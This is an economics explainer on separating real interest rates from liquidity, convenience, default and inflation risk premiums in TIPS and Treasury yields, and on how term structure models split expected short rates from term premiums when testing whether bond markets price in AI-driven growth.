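An ordinary Treasury costs more than a TIPS and a swap that together make the same payments. Fleckenstein and colleagues found that this gap narrows when more capital flows into the markets, and concluded that it persists because investors are slow to move money in to exploit it. To measure the real rate, we also need to know which of the three is mispriced.

If TIPS are cheap because they are hard to sell, their yield overstates the real rate, and the whole gap should be subtracted. A gap of 30 basis points would then lower the estimated real rate by the same amount. The bid-ask spreads support this reading. So does Kim and colleagues' finding that their estimate of the premium tends to rise when the stock market becomes more volatile or when risky companies have to pay more to borrow.

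The TIPS price could also be right and the nominal price too high. Investors accept a lower yield on Treasuries because they are safe and easy to sell, and economists call this forgone yield the convenience value. If only nominal Treasuries have it, the TIPS yield needs no correction, but anyone starting from the nominal yield has to add the convenience value back. Durham (2023), in *Nominal U.S. Treasuries Embed Liquidity Premiums, Too*, estimated a separate liquidity premium for nominal Treasuries from 1987 to 2023. It was negative on average, which is consistent with buyers paying for convenience. TIPS may also have some convenience value, since the same government backs them, and in that case the true real rate is above the TIPS yield.

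Dittmar and colleagues attribute a significant part of the gap to the risk that the US government defaults. Nominal Treasuries and TIPS rank equally in a default, so it isn't obvious why default risk should affect them differently. The answer is inflation. If prices jump when the government defaults, a nominal bond has already lost much of its real value, and losing half of what remains costs the holder less than losing half of a TIPS. For small default probabilities, their formula is approximately

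**gap = p × (L_TIPS − L_nominal × e^(−κ))**

Here p is the yearly probability of default, adjusted upward because investors especially dislike losses at such times. L_TIPS and L_nominal are the shares of each bond that holders lose, and κ is the jump in the logarithm of the price level. Suppose p is 1.2%, holders lose half of either bond, and prices double. Default risk then adds 60 basis points to the TIPS yield and 30 to the nominal yield, a gap of 30. To find the riskless real rate, one would have to subtract 60 basis points, or twice the gap, from the TIPS yield.

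That is more default risk than investors seem to have priced in. After the financial crisis, insurance against a US default cost about 20 to 40 basis points a year. If the TIPS yield contained that much default risk, and we again assume that prices would double, the formula would give a gap of only 10 to 20 basis points. Default risk could then explain a third to two thirds of a 30-point gap. In *The Inflation-Indexed Bond Puzzle*, Fleckenstein (2012) also found that nominal bonds were expensive relative to indexed ones on average across the G7 countries. Fear of a US default can't easily explain that, although other governments can default too. The illiquidity of TIPS seems the most likely main cause, with some contribution from the other two.

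### The shrinking convenience value

The convenience value of Treasuries has fallen a good deal. One of the two measures of it in *America's Risky Debt* (Lustig 2026) is the yield on top-rated US corporate bonds, minus the cost of insuring them against default, minus the Treasury yield. This averaged roughly 30 to 60 basis points before the 2008 crisis, then jumped to about 300 in the crisis and 240 in March 2020. Since 2022 it has been close to zero and at times negative.

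The other measure compares Treasuries with the government bonds of other rich countries, after converting those bonds' payments into dollars. From 2017 to 2025, it averaged −18 basis points at five years and −22 at ten, which means investors required a higher yield from the US government than from the others. Lustig thinks this is largely because they worry about US deficits.

When the convenience value falls, Treasury yields rise even if nobody expects higher short rates. Going by the corporate-bond measure, this could account for 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points of the difference between today's yields and those before 2008. Forward rates may have risen by more. Lustig cites evidence that short-term Treasuries kept their convenience value during the tariff turmoil of April 2025 while long-term ones lost theirs. If the ten-year yield rises by 20 basis points for this reason and the five-year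 yield doesn't move, the 5y5y forward rate rises by 40 basis points.

Both measures compare Treasuries with bonds from other issuers, so they don't measure whether nominal Treasuries lost convenience value relative to TIPS. This matters for the AI test because, if TIPS lost convenience value too, part of the recent rise in real yields has nothing to do with expected short rates. If only nominal Treasuries lost it, TIPS yields would be unaffected and the swap gap should have shrunk. The twenty-year average of the swap gap is too coarse to distinguish these cases.

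### Starting from the nominal yield

Using nominal bond yields avoids the problems of the TIPS market but requires an estimate of the inflation risk premium, which can be positive or negative.

The sign of the inflation risk premium depends on whether inflation tends to be high in bad times or good times. Suppose inflation next year will be either 4% or 0%, with equal odds, so expected inflation is 2%. Suppose also that investors value an extra dollar 50% more in bad times than in good times. If the 4% inflation comes in bad times, nominal bonds lose purchasing power when investors most need the money, so investors want about 0.4 percentage points of extra yield. If it comes in good times instead, nominal bonds hold their value best in bad times, and investors accept a yield about 0.4 points lower. An earlier draft by Andreasen and colleagues derives the general rule that the premium is positive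 only if a dollar tends to lose purchasing power when investors value extra consumption most.

In the 1970s and 1980s, investors worried about high inflation with weak growth, and Kim and colleagues believe that the inflation risk premium was large and positive. In more recent decades, investors have worried more about low inflation with weak growth, which pushes the premium towards zero or below. Bekaert and Ermolov (2021), in *International Yield Co-movements*, found that the premium fell in the United States, Britain and France between 2004 and 2019. Policy can also matter. When Abrahams and colleagues applied their model to Britain, they found that the premium dropped sharply in the years after the country adopted an inflation target in 1992.

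Covitz and Engstrom (2026), in *Why have far-forward nominal Treasury rates increased so much*, concluded that the inflation risk premium was about zero and had not risen, despite the supply shocks since 2020. Those shocks might have been expected to bring the premium back, because they raise inflation and weaken growth at the same time. To estimate the premium, they subtracted a survey-based measure of expected inflation from the forward breakeven rate for the year that begins nine years from now. Both were near 2%.

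Their calculation measures the inflation risk premium minus the liquidity premium, because they don't correct the TIPS yields. Bekaert and Ermolov point out that one can get only this difference from bond yields and surveys. If the liquidity premium is 0.3 points, the inflation risk premium is 0.3 rather than zero. The survey measure introduces an error in the opposite direction. It is a perceived long-run inflation target, and the Fed sets its target for the PCE index, which usually rises about 0.3 points a year more slowly than the CPI used for TIPS. The two errors are about the same size, so an answer near zero may still be right.

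Errors in expected inflation matter little for short-run changes in yields, according to Duffee (2013), *Expected inflation and other determinants of Treasury yields*. He used 45 years of quarterly data and took investors' expectations from surveys, which tend to predict inflation at least as well as statistical models do. Unexpected quarterly changes in the ten-year yield had a standard deviation of about 55 to 60 basis points, compared with 20 to 25 for unexpected changes in forecasters' average expected inflation over those ten years. Dividing the square of the second number by the square of the first gives the share of the variance in yield shocks that comes from news about expected inflation. This share was near 20% in a sample dominated by the inflation of the 1970s and early 1980s, and near 10% after Alan Greenspan became Fed chairman in 1987.

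Estimates from some earlier models ranged from 3% to 150%. The share can exceed 100% if real rates tend to fall when expected inflation rises. Duffee attributes much of this disagreement to restrictions economists had placed on how risk premiums behave, and he leaves those restrictions out.

The other 80 to 90% in Duffee's result includes both news about real short rates and changes in term premiums, which for a nominal bond include the inflation risk premium. He found that the data could not separate real-rate news from term premiums. His result applies to surprises within a quarter. Over decades, inflation and nominal yields rise and fall together, so expected inflation matters much more for comparisons between, say, 1980 and today.

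Chow, Halperin and Mazlish estimate real rates in their cross-country data by subtracting survey forecasts of inflation from nominal yields. This is practical because only a few countries have a usable market in indexed bonds. However, the resulting rate still reflects the inflation risk premium, along with any convenience value or default risk.

D'Amico and colleagues cite an estimate that Britain's inflation risk premium was above 2% until the late 1980s. A survey-based real rate for Britain in those years would therefore be more than two points too high, and it would appear to fall as the premium fell. Under the one-line formula with σ at 1, a two-point error in the real rate is equivalent to two points of expected growth. If inflation risk premiums were unrelated to growth, they would only add noise to the relationship between real rates and growth across countries. But countries with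 unstable inflation often have unusual growth as well, so the premiums could bias the estimated relationship in either direction.

### One ten-year yield, two routes

Take the ten-year yields of 16 November 2026 again: 5.12% nominal and 2.92% on TIPS, with breakeven inflation of 2.20%. Suppose that investors expected CPI inflation of 2.30%, which is the Fed's target plus 0.3 points for the difference between the indexes. Suppose also that the swap gap was at its long-run average of 0.30 points. The swap rate would then have been 2.50% and the inflation risk premium 0.20 points. Each explanation of the gap gives a different real yield:

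| Explanation of the gap | Starting from TIPS | Starting from the nominal yield | Real yield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TIPS are hard to sell | 2.92 − 0.30 | 5.12 − 2.30 − 0.20 | 2.62% |
| Nominal Treasuries have a convenience value | 2.92 | 5.12 + 0.30 − 2.30 − 0.20 | 2.92% |
| The US may default (half of each bond lost, prices double) | 2.92 − 0.60 | 5.12 − 0.30 − 2.30 − 0.20 | 2.32% |

The two routes had to agree in every row because the inflation risk premium came from the swap rate, so their agreement is no evidence that the answer is right. The uncertainty is the 0.6-point range across the rows, and it would be wider if the swap gap were not at its average. That range is about a fifth of the three points that a jump in growth from 2% to 5% would add under the one-line formula.

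Subtracting the inflation forecast alone gives 5.12 − 2.30 = 2.82%, which is inside the range. But this figure rises by as much as the forecast falls. If investors expected 2.0% inflation instead of 2.3%, it would be 3.12%, while the figures that start from TIPS would not change.

The choice of route also affects how much real yields seem to have risen during 2026. Richter (2026), in *10-Year TIPS v. 10-Year Treasury Securities*, reported a ten-year TIPS yield of 2.16% on 22 May and breakeven inflation of about 2.4%, which implies a nominal yield of about 4.56%. By 16 November the TIPS yield had risen by 0.76 percentage points and the nominal yield by only about 0.56. The real yield therefore rose by 0.76 points if the liquidity premium was constant, or by about 0.56 if the inflation forecast and inflation risk premium were constant. The difference could reflect lower expected inflation,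 a lower inflation risk premium or a higher liquidity premium, and the two yields alone can't show which.

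## How do models separate expected short rates from the term premium?

Removing the liquidity and inflation risk premiums leaves a real yield that still contains the real term premium. Term premiums can be large. At the end of 2003 the nominal forward rate ten years ahead was above 6%, but over the next two years market commentators seldom expected the Fed's policy rate to settle outside a range of 3% to 5%. Kim and Orphanides (2005), in *Term Structure Estimation with Survey Data on Interest Rate Forecasts*, note that few people at the time would have found the forward curve believable as a forecast.

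No market price shows the term premium separately, so economists estimate it with a term structure model. The standard one is the Gaussian affine model, in which shocks are normally distributed with constant variance (Gaussian) and the logarithm of every bond price is a constant plus multiples of a few factors (affine).

### One set of factors, two processes

The factors, written X, summarize the state of the bond market. Typical ones are the general level of yields, the slope from short to long maturities, and the curvature in between. From one period to the next they follow

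**X(t+1) = μ + ΦX(t) + shock**

and the short rate depends on them through

**r(t) = δ₀ + δ₁X(t)**

Φ measures persistence, or how much of today's position carries over into the next period. These two equations are enough to forecast the short rate at any horizon.

They are not enough to price bonds, because investors want compensation for risk. Insurance works in a similar way. If one house in a thousand burns down each year and cover costs $2 per $1,000, the price is what it would be if two houses in a thousand burned down and nobody minded risk. Investors who dislike losing money when rates rise likewise pay prices that would make sense if rates were going to rise more than they really expect. The model therefore prices bonds with a second, risk-adjusted process for the same factors:

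**X(t+1) = μ̃ + Φ̃X(t) + shock, with μ̃ = μ − λ₀ and Φ̃ = Φ − λ₁**

λ₀ is the constant part of the price of risk, and λ₁ lets that price vary with the factors. If both are zero, the two processes are identical and there is no term premium.

A bond with n periods left will have n − 1 periods left one period from now. Its price today is next period's price, averaged under the risk-adjusted process and discounted at today's short rate. Applying this rule repeatedly gives a log price of Aₙ + BₙX(t). In the notation of Abrahams and colleagues, the coefficients are

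**Aₙ = Aₙ₋₁ + Bₙ₋₁μ̃ + ½Bₙ₋₁²Σ − δ₀**

**Bₙ = Bₙ₋₁Φ̃ − δ₁**

Both start at zero, since a bond due today is worth its face value. Σ is the variance of the shocks, and the term containing it produces the convexity effect. With several factors instead of one, the B's are lists of numbers, and Φ and Σ are tables of numbers. Because one recursion prices every maturity, no combination of bonds offers a riskless profit.

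The same model can price TIPS if inflation is also a linear function of the factors, π₀ + π₁X(t). Because an indexed bond's dollar payment grows with prices, its recursion replaces Bₙ₋₁ with Bₙ₋₁ + π₁ and δ₀ with δ₀ − π₀.

The forward rate for a future period then equals the risk-adjusted forecast of the short rate minus the convexity effect. The term premium is the difference between two forecasts:

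**forward term premium = risk-adjusted forecast − actual forecast**

### A forward rate in three parts

Suppose that the only factor is the real short rate itself and that each step is one year.

- The real short rate is 1% today.
- Its long-run mean is 2%.
- Its persistence is 0.9, so each year it closes a tenth of its distance from the mean.
- A typical yearly shock is one percentage point.
- The price of risk adds 0.1 points to the yearly drift under the risk-adjusted process.

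In the notation above, μ is 0.2%, Φ is 0.9, λ₀ is −0.1% and λ₁ is zero. μ̃ is therefore 0.3%, and the risk-adjusted process converges to 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 3% instead of 2%. With this price of risk, a ten-year zero-coupon bond, whose value typically changes by about 6% over a year, earns on average about 0.6 percentage points a year more than short loans.

The recursion begins with the one-year bond, for which B₁ = −1 and A₁ = 0, so its yield is the short rate, 1%. For the two-year bond, B₂ = −1 × 0.9 − 1 = −1.9 and A₂ = −0.003 + 0.00005 = −0.00295. Its log price is −0.00295 − 1.9 × 0.01 = −0.02195, which implies a yield of about 1.10% and a forward rate of about 1.20% for the second year.

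Continuing to the year that begins ten years from now, only 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35 of today's distance from the mean remains. The actual forecast is 2 − 0.35 × 1 = 1.65%. The risk-adjusted forecast is 3 − 0.35 × 2 = 2.30%. The term premium is the difference, 0.65 points. B₁₀ is −6.51, so the convexity effect is ½ × 6.51² × 0.01², or 0.21 points. The forward rate is

**2.09% = 1.65% expected short rate + 0.65% term premium − 0.21% convexity effect**

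Published estimates differ in whether they count the convexity effect as part of the term premium or the expected rate. Christensen and Rudebusch (2019), in *A New Normal for Interest Rates?*, define the term premium as the yield minus the average expected short rate, which would make the premium in the example 0.44 points. Abrahams and colleagues calculate expected inflation by rerunning the recursion with the price of risk set to zero. Doing the same for the short rate would leave the premium at 0.65 points but lower the expected rate to 1.44%.

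### Why prices alone can't fix the split

μ and Φ, which describe where the short rate is actually heading, appear nowhere in the pricing recursion. One can change them freely and adjust the λ's to compensate, and every bond price stays the same. All the rows below fit the example's yield curve perfectly:

| Long-run mean | Persistence | Expected short rate in ten years | Term premium (points) | Forward rate |
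| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.90 | 1.65% | 0.65 | 2.09% |
| 3% | 0.90 | 2.30% | 0.00 | 2.09% |
| 0.5% | 0.90 | 0.67% | 1.63 | 2.09% |
| 2% | 0.98 | 1.18% | 1.12 | 2.09% |
| 2% | 0.70 | 1.97% | 0.33 | 2.09% |

Choosing among these rows requires evidence about how the short rate behaves, which normally comes from its history. But real rates move slowly. With a persistence of 0.9, half of any deviation from the mean remains after six and a half years, so a 25-year sample contains only a few complete swings. The average of the example's short rate over 25 years would typically miss its long-run mean by about 1.6 percentage points, and even a century's average would typically miss by nearly one point. Observing the rate daily instead of yearly barely helps, because it adds no new swings.

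In the Bank of England paper *Expectations, risk premia and information spanning in dynamic term structure model estimation*, Guimarães (2014) describes an imbalance of information between the risk-adjusted and actual processes for short rates. Each day's yield curve shows the risk-adjusted path up to fifty years ahead, but the actual process has only one history, which covers forty years or less for many countries. In his simulations, seeing a whole yield curve each period was as informative as more than 1,000 years of data on the risk-adjusted process.

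Short samples also bias the estimates. An average calculated from a few decades of data lies close to the rates observed in those decades, so rates seem to return to their mean faster than they really do. The model's expected rates for distant years are then too stable, and it attributes to the term premium yield movements that were caused by changes in expectations. Economists can correct for this bias, but Abrahams and colleagues chose not to, citing work by Jonathan Wright showing that corrected models imply implausibly volatile expectations of nominal short rates.

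### Which bonds and how many factors?

Several models estimate expected real short rates for the United States, and most of them use nominal and TIPS yields together. Christensen, Lopez and Rudebusch (2010), in *Inflation Expectations and Risk Premiums in an Arbitrage-Free Model*, first modelled the two markets separately. The slopes of the two curves had a correlation of 0.92, so the joint model gives them a common slope factor. Its four factors are a nominal level, a real level, and a shared slope and curvature. Instead of including a liquidity factor, the paper leaves out TIPS yields from before 2003, when the market was very thin.

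The Federal Reserve model of Kim and colleagues has three factors that drive nominal yields, real yields and expected inflation, plus a separate liquidity factor for TIPS. The liquidity factor was added because, in a regression, nominal yields at three maturities explained only 32% of the variation in the ten-year breakeven rate between 1999 and early 2007. If TIPS yields were true real yields, nominal yields should explain most of that variation, since expected inflation and the inflation risk premium are both parts of a nominal yield. The model also uses consumer prices and surveys, and its estimates now go back to 1983, fourteen years before the first TIPS.

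Abrahams and colleagues use six factors. Three summarize nominal yields, two summarize what those three and liquidity leave unexplained in TIPS yields, and the sixth is their index of trading conditions. Most economists estimate such models with a numerical search, which is slow and can stop at a wrong answer. Abrahams and colleagues need mainly ordinary regressions, in three steps:

1. Regressing each month's factors on the previous month's gives the actual process, μ and Φ.
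2. Regressing monthly bond returns on this month's and last month's factors shows how each bond responds to both.
3. Comparing the two sets of responses across bonds gives the risk-adjusted process, μ̃ and Φ̃.

Subtracting one process from the other gives the price of risk. Finding how inflation depends on the factors still requires a small search. The model fits yields closely, with average errors of at most about 2.5 basis points at any maturity.

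A close fit to yields is limited evidence that a model has separated expected short rates from the term premium correctly, because it tests only the risk-adjusted process. Christensen and Rudebusch (2019) suggest that the flexibility that lets the six-factor model fit so well may make its estimate of the actual process less accurate.

Christensen and Rudebusch see a further danger in modeling nominal and inflation-indexed bonds together. A joint model must estimate inflation expectations and the inflation risk premium as well as real rates, and a mistake about inflation can distort its other estimates. Nominal short rates also stood near zero from 2009 to 2015 and could hardly fall further, a limit that a model with normally distributed shocks ignores. In 2026 Christensen and Rudebusch added that the unusual inflation since the pandemic makes such mistakes more likely.

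Their own 2019 models use TIPS alone and fit the prices of individual bonds instead of points on a fitted curve. One version has three factors and 17 parameters. The other adds a liquidity factor that affects each bond differently, which brings the total to 151 parameters and cuts the typical yield error from 8.7 to 4.3 basis points. The drawback of both models is that their data begin only in 1998.

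### Where rates settle in the long run

All of these models assume that the factors eventually return to fixed means, so the real short rate expected in the distant future is a constant. The published estimates of Christensen, Lopez and Rudebusch imply that it is about 2.1%. In the TIPS-only models, it is about 1.1% without the liquidity factor and 1.9% with it. Abrahams and colleagues set the long-run mean of each factor to its average between 1999 and 2014. The policy rate was near zero for the last six of those years, which probably helps explain why their expected nominal short rate five to ten years ahead stayed close to 2%. With expected inflation near 2.5%, that implies an expected real short rate of about −0.5%.

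The assumption does little harm at the horizon Christensen and Rudebusch study. They focus on the average expected real short rate five to ten years ahead because they doubt that the data can show where rates settle after that. They also report that their main results hold even if the factors have no fixed mean.

It is a far bigger problem for a test of what investors expect from AI in the 2040s and 2050s. In the three-factor TIPS-only model, the slowest-fading component of real rates shrinks by about 10% a year, almost exactly as in the worked example. At that speed, today's short rate would have to jump by about 24 percentage points to raise the rate expected thirty years from now by one point. If investors became convinced that growth would rise permanently in the 2040s, and this raised the thirty-year forward rate by three points, the model would still count almost all of the increase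 as term premium.

### What the models have found

| Model | Data | Factors | Long-run real short rate | Main finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Christensen and colleagues (2010) | Nominal yields from 1995 and TIPS yields from 2003, to March 2008 | 4, none for liquidity | Constant, about 2.1% | Expected ten-year inflation stayed between 2.15% and 2.40% |
| Kim and colleagues | Nominal yields, TIPS yields, consumer prices and surveys, now from 1983 | 3, plus liquidity | Constant, with surveys helping to set it | Leaving out TIPS liquidity distorts estimates of expected inflation |
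| Abrahams and colleagues | Nominal yields, TIPS yields and a liquidity index, 1999–2014 | 6, including liquidity | Constant, based on averages for the sample | Real term premiums drive most of the variation in nominal ones |
| Christensen and Rudebusch (2019) | Prices of individual TIPS, 1998–2016 | 3, or 4 with liquidity | Constant, about 1.1% or 1.9% | The expected real short rate fell by about two points |

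Only the models estimated on TIPS alone were built mainly to measure the expected real short rate. Averaged across the two versions, the rate expected five to ten years ahead fell from just over 2% in the late 1990s to near zero in 2016, about half the fall in long-term Treasury yields. To test the precision of this estimate, Christensen and Rudebusch simulated bond prices from the three-factor version and re-estimated the model on each simulated set. The typical error was about one percentage point, so the estimates are fairly convincing evidence of a fall but not of the level in any single year.

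In a New York Fed study, Abrahams and colleagues find that the term premium in nominal forward rates five to ten years ahead varies mostly because of its real part, with the inflation risk premium accounting for a relatively small share of the variation. If that is right, using TIPS to remove inflation leaves the more volatile premium in place. The estimated real term premium in the 5y5y TIPS forward rate fell from about 3% to around 1% in 2011 and 2012, then jumped in 2013 when investors began to expect the Fed to buy fewer bonds.

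The explanation for how the Fed's bond purchases lowered yields depends on the split between expected short rates and the term premium. On sixteen days with major announcements about the purchases, the ten-year real yield fell by a total of 132 basis points. According to the model, the real term premium fell by 161 basis points and expected real short rates rose slightly. Michael Bauer and Glenn Rudebusch had argued that the purchases worked partly by signalling lower future policy rates, which would have reduced expected short rates.

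Reactions to ordinary interest-rate decisions give some support to Abrahams and colleagues' model. Before the financial crisis, a surprise change in the policy rate moved real forward rates, even those more than ten years ahead, and the model attributes this almost entirely to the term premium. That is plausible, since one month's policy decision seems unlikely to change the real short rate a decade later. But as the economists note, the model would give much the same result for any news, because its factors mostly return to their means within five to ten years. The finding therefore depends partly on the persistence they estimated from sixteen years of data.

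### How surveys anchor the estimates

Survey firms regularly ask forecasters what they expect short-term rates to be. The answers bear directly on the actual process, which yields don't reveal. In the worked example, suppose forecasters expect the real short rate to rise from 1% today to 1.41% in five years and 1.65% in ten. The second increase, 0.24 points, is 59% of the first, 0.41 points. A persistence of 0.9 a year implies that slowdown, and the path then levels off at 2%. Two forecasts made on a single day are therefore enough to identify the first row of the table, which decades of interest rate data could not do reliably.

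Survey forecasts are noisy, so Kim and Orphanides treat each one as the model's expected short rate plus an error. They estimate the typical size of the errors from the data. If the surveys were useless, the estimated errors would be huge and the surveys would have almost no influence.

Kim and Orphanides estimated expected short rates from US Treasury yields and forecasts of the three-month Treasury bill rate from the Blue Chip survey of professional forecasters. When they used yields alone, data from 1990–2003 and from 1965–2003 gave quite different histories of expected short rates since 1990, and those from the shorter sample looked unreasonable in some respects. Adding the forecasts made the estimates stable and sensible. In simulations with artificial data, it also reduced the bias and imprecision that came from using yields alone.

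Guimarães found that surveys help mainly by pinning down the long-run mean of interest rates, and have little effect on the estimated persistence. In his simulations, adding a set of forecasts like those available in the United States and Britain improved the estimates more than adding 100 years of interest-rate data. Noisier surveys, or surveys covering fewer horizons, still helped at least as much as doubling the sample. Limiting how much the price of risk could vary, a common alternative to using surveys, did not produce stable estimates.

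### Does this only return the forecasters' opinion?

The AI argument relies on bond prices because investors with money at stake might know something that professional forecasters don't. Anchoring a model to surveys of those forecasters weakens that rationale. Suppose investors in the example expect a short rate of 2.30% in ten years and want no term premium, as in the second row of the table, while forecasters expect 1.65%. The forward rate is 2.09% in both cases. A model anchored to the surveys will estimate an expected rate of 1.65% and wrongly attribute the 0.65-point difference between investors' and forecasters' expectations to a term premium.

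In 2010, Christensen and colleagues similarly questioned whether survey respondents and investors have the same information. Earlier research had also found that interest rate forecasts were sometimes biased or failed to use available information.

Guimarães gives evidence that the circularity is less serious for changes in expected rates than for their level. After estimating the model with surveys, he calculated the split from yields alone, and the results hardly changed. Day-to-day movements in the expected short rate therefore come from bond prices, not from the latest survey. He also found little conflict between fitting the yields and fitting the surveys, though he notes that large survey errors could produce the same result. Some circularity remains even for changes, because the surveys helped to set the parameters that divide each change in yields between expectations and premium.

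Models that don't use surveys provide a better check. Abrahams and colleagues used no survey data, yet their model's estimate of expected inflation five to ten years ahead stayed near 2.5%, as did the Blue Chip forecasts. The expected real short rate from the TIPS-only models also moved closely with the one implied by Blue Chip forecasts, and both fell markedly in the early 2000s. Investors and forecasters apparently held similar views in those years, so anchoring a model to surveys would have introduced little error.

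That agreement dates from before 2017, when few people in either group would have been thinking about transformative AI. If the two groups have since come to disagree, a model anchored to surveys will tend not to show it, especially beyond ten years, where there are few forecasts and the model relies on its estimated long-run mean. Models without surveys are anchored instead to the average behaviour of interest rates since the 1990s. If an investor expects AI to make future rates depart from that average, neither kind of model has a direct way to include that view in its expected short rates.

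## How far apart are the models, and why?

Christensen and Rudebusch used four term structure models to estimate r-star in August 2026. Since 2020, the highest and lowest estimates have generally been about one percentage point apart. The estimates are more consistent in direction, since all four have risen by roughly a point or more from their lows in 2020 or 2021.

| Model | Date of its low | Rise from that low to September 2025 (points) | Rise from January 2020 to September 2025 (points) |
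| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Christensen and colleagues (2010) | August 2020 | 0.96 | 0.6 |
| Federal Reserve (Kim and colleagues) | August 2020 | 1.47 | 0.9 |
| TIPS only | November 2021 | 1.23 | 0.6 |
| TIPS only, with a liquidity factor | May 2021 | 1.00 | 0.3 |

The last column is the paper's average daily change for each series multiplied by the number of trading days, so it is accurate only to about a tenth of a point. It is still the fairer comparison because it measures every series from the same date, and on that basis the largest rise is about three times the smallest. Measuring each series from its own lowest day makes the rises look larger and more alike.

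By the same calculation, the raw 5y5y TIPS forward rate rose by about 2.0 points over the period. In the models, higher expected short rates therefore account for between a sixth and just under half of that rise, and premiums account for most of the rest.

Surveys and macroeconomic estimates show a similar pattern. Subtracting the inflation forecast from the policy-rate forecast in the Blue Chip survey gives a real rate for a five-year period that begins about five years ahead. That rate fell by just over two percentage points before the pandemic and regained one point between 2020 and 2025. The longer-run projections of Federal Reserve policymakers followed much the same path. A macroeconomic model by Marco Del Negro and colleagues, which separates the permanent part of the real rate from temporary swings, shows a smaller fall and rise. Christensen and Rudebusch also cite a 2026 paper by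 Del Negro, Elbarmi and Pham, who find a statistically significant rise of a little more than one percentage point in r-star in the United States.

These sources overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The Federal Reserve model and the Del Negro model both use survey forecasts as data, and all four term structure models use TIPS prices. Apart from the policymakers' projections, which refer to an undated "longer run", the estimates all describe roughly the period five to ten years ahead, which in late 2026 means 2031 to 2036. Estimating the expected real short rate for 2045 requires extending a model beyond the horizon that economists use it for, and the result then depends mostly on the model's persistence.

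### What persistence does to a distant forecast

If the real short rate is one percentage point above its long-run mean today and its annual persistence is φ, the expected deviation after n years is φⁿ percentage points. The table shows this deviation in basis points, using seven and a half years as the midpoint of the usual r-star horizon.

| Annual persistence | Half-life | After 7.5 years | After 15 years | After 25 years |
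| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.85 | 4 years | 30 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 14 years | 68 | 46 | 28 |
| 0.99 | 69 years | 93 | 86 | 78 |

At the usual horizon, the highest value is about three times the lowest. After 25 years it is about 45 times the lowest.

We therefore can't infer much about the 2050s from the recent rise in r-star alone. The four estimates rose by an average of 1.16 points from their lows. If the rate expected seven and a half years ahead rose by that much, the rate expected 25 years ahead rose by 0.07 points if persistence is 0.85, by 0.47 points if it is 0.95, and by 0.97 points if it is 0.99.

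Disagreement about the level of rates doesn't fade in the same way, because each model's forecast approaches its own long-run mean. In the versions published in 2010 and 2019, the means of three of these models were 2.1%, 1.1% and 1.9%. Far enough ahead, the forecasts differ by as much as those means do.

TIPS have traded for not quite thirty years, which is barely enough to tell the three values of persistence apart. Regressing each year's rate on the previous year's, the obvious method, tends to give too low an estimate. A 1954 approximation puts the average shortfall at about (1 + 3φ)/T, where φ is the true persistence and T is the number of years of data. With thirty years of data, a true persistence of 0.85 gives an average estimate of 0.73, while 0.95 gives 0.82 and 0.99 gives about 0.86. Single estimates typically differ from these averages by around 0.1, so an economist who gets an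 estimate of 0.8 can't rule out any of the three.

Adding other kinds of data doesn't necessarily help. Duffee estimated two versions of a model on data from 1968 to 2012. In the first, the correlation between the real short rate in one quarter and the real short rate two years later was 0.55. The second version added an index of national economic activity and the latest inflation figure, and the correlation fell to 0.19.

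The activity index was the main reason for the difference between the two versions. Both use forecasters' expectations of GDP growth, which fluctuate from quarter to quarter. The first version treats much of that movement as noise and links the real rate to the slow-moving remainder. The activity index moves closely with the growth forecasts, so the second version treats the same movement as genuine, and movements in the real rate become short-lived too. Duffee does not conclude that the second version is better, since both may be misspecified. He also found too little evidence in standard statistical tests to say whether real rates return to a fixed mean.

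### Correcting the bias

Bauer, Rudebusch and Wu (2011), in *Correcting Estimation Bias in Dynamic Term Structure Models*, measured how much the bias from short samples matters. They took a standard three-factor model of nominal Treasury yields, with monthly data from 1990 to 2007, and corrected it by simulation:

1. Guess the true parameters that govern how the factors move over time.
2. Simulate many artificial histories of the same length as the real one.
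3. Estimate the parameters from each artificial history in the ordinary way, and average the results.
4. Adjust the guess until this average matches the ordinary estimate from the real data.

The final guess is the corrected estimate. One can match either the mean or the median of the simulated estimates, and the two give different corrections because the estimates' distribution is skewed.

| | Uncorrected | Median-corrected | Mean-corrected |
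| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half-life of a shock to the level of yields | 2 years | 11 years | 22 years |
| Share of the shock left after five years | 16% | 75% | 93% |
| Standard deviation of the short rate expected in four years (points) | 0.39 | 1.33 | 1.64 |
| Standard deviation of the forward rate (points) | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

All three versions fit the yields equally well, with a typical error of about six basis points. With the correction, lower expected short rates explain a considerable part of the long decline in forward rates, which otherwise looks like a fall in the term premium. The corrected term premium also rises in recessions, as most theories of risk predict, while the uncorrected one does not.

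The correction shows that the ordinary estimate is too low, but it doesn't give a reliable replacement. Two other ways of correcting the mean gave half-lives of 12 years and more than 40 years, compared with 22 in the table. When Bauer and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 artificial data sets, more than half of the corrected estimates initially implied that shocks grow over time instead of fading. They shrank the correction in these cases until shocks faded again. This is sensible for a forecast four years ahead, but a forecast for the 2050s could depend heavily on where the shrinking stops.

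The correction can also go too far. In a second model, estimated on data from 1985 to 2011, it raised the standard deviation of the short rate expected five to ten years ahead from 1.06 to 1.71 percentage points, compared with 1.76 for the forward rate. Jonathan Wright warned about this implausible result, in which expectations move almost as much as the forward rate.

### A mean that moves

John Cochrane's *Commentary* (2007) described the underlying difficulty during a debate about why long-term rates had fallen while the Fed was raising short rates. Alan Greenspan had called this a conundrum. Cochrane compared the episode with the recovery of 1994–96, when distant forward rates also fell overall, and thought the two differed little.

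He also pointed out what was later called a knife-edge problem. If one assumes that interest rates return to a fixed mean, nearly all long-run movement in yields must come from the term premium, rather than from expectations, as it would if rates followed a random walk and the best forecast were always today's rate. Few economists find either conclusion believable, yet the data can't easily distinguish a random walk from a very slow return to the mean.

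The two answers differ greatly for a distant forward rate. Suppose the short rate and the forward rate 25 years ahead both rise by two points. Under a random walk, the expected rate 25 years ahead also rises by two points. With a persistence of 0.95 it rises by 0.55 points, and with 0.85 by 0.03 points.

*Interest Rates Under Falling Stars* (Bauer and Rudebusch, 2017) proposed a model between the extremes, in which interest rates return fairly quickly to a trend, but the trend can drift permanently. For nominal rates, the trend is expected long-run inflation plus r-star. One version of the model takes the trend from inflation surveys and existing estimates of r-star. Another infers it from yields alone, assuming that it moves smoothly.

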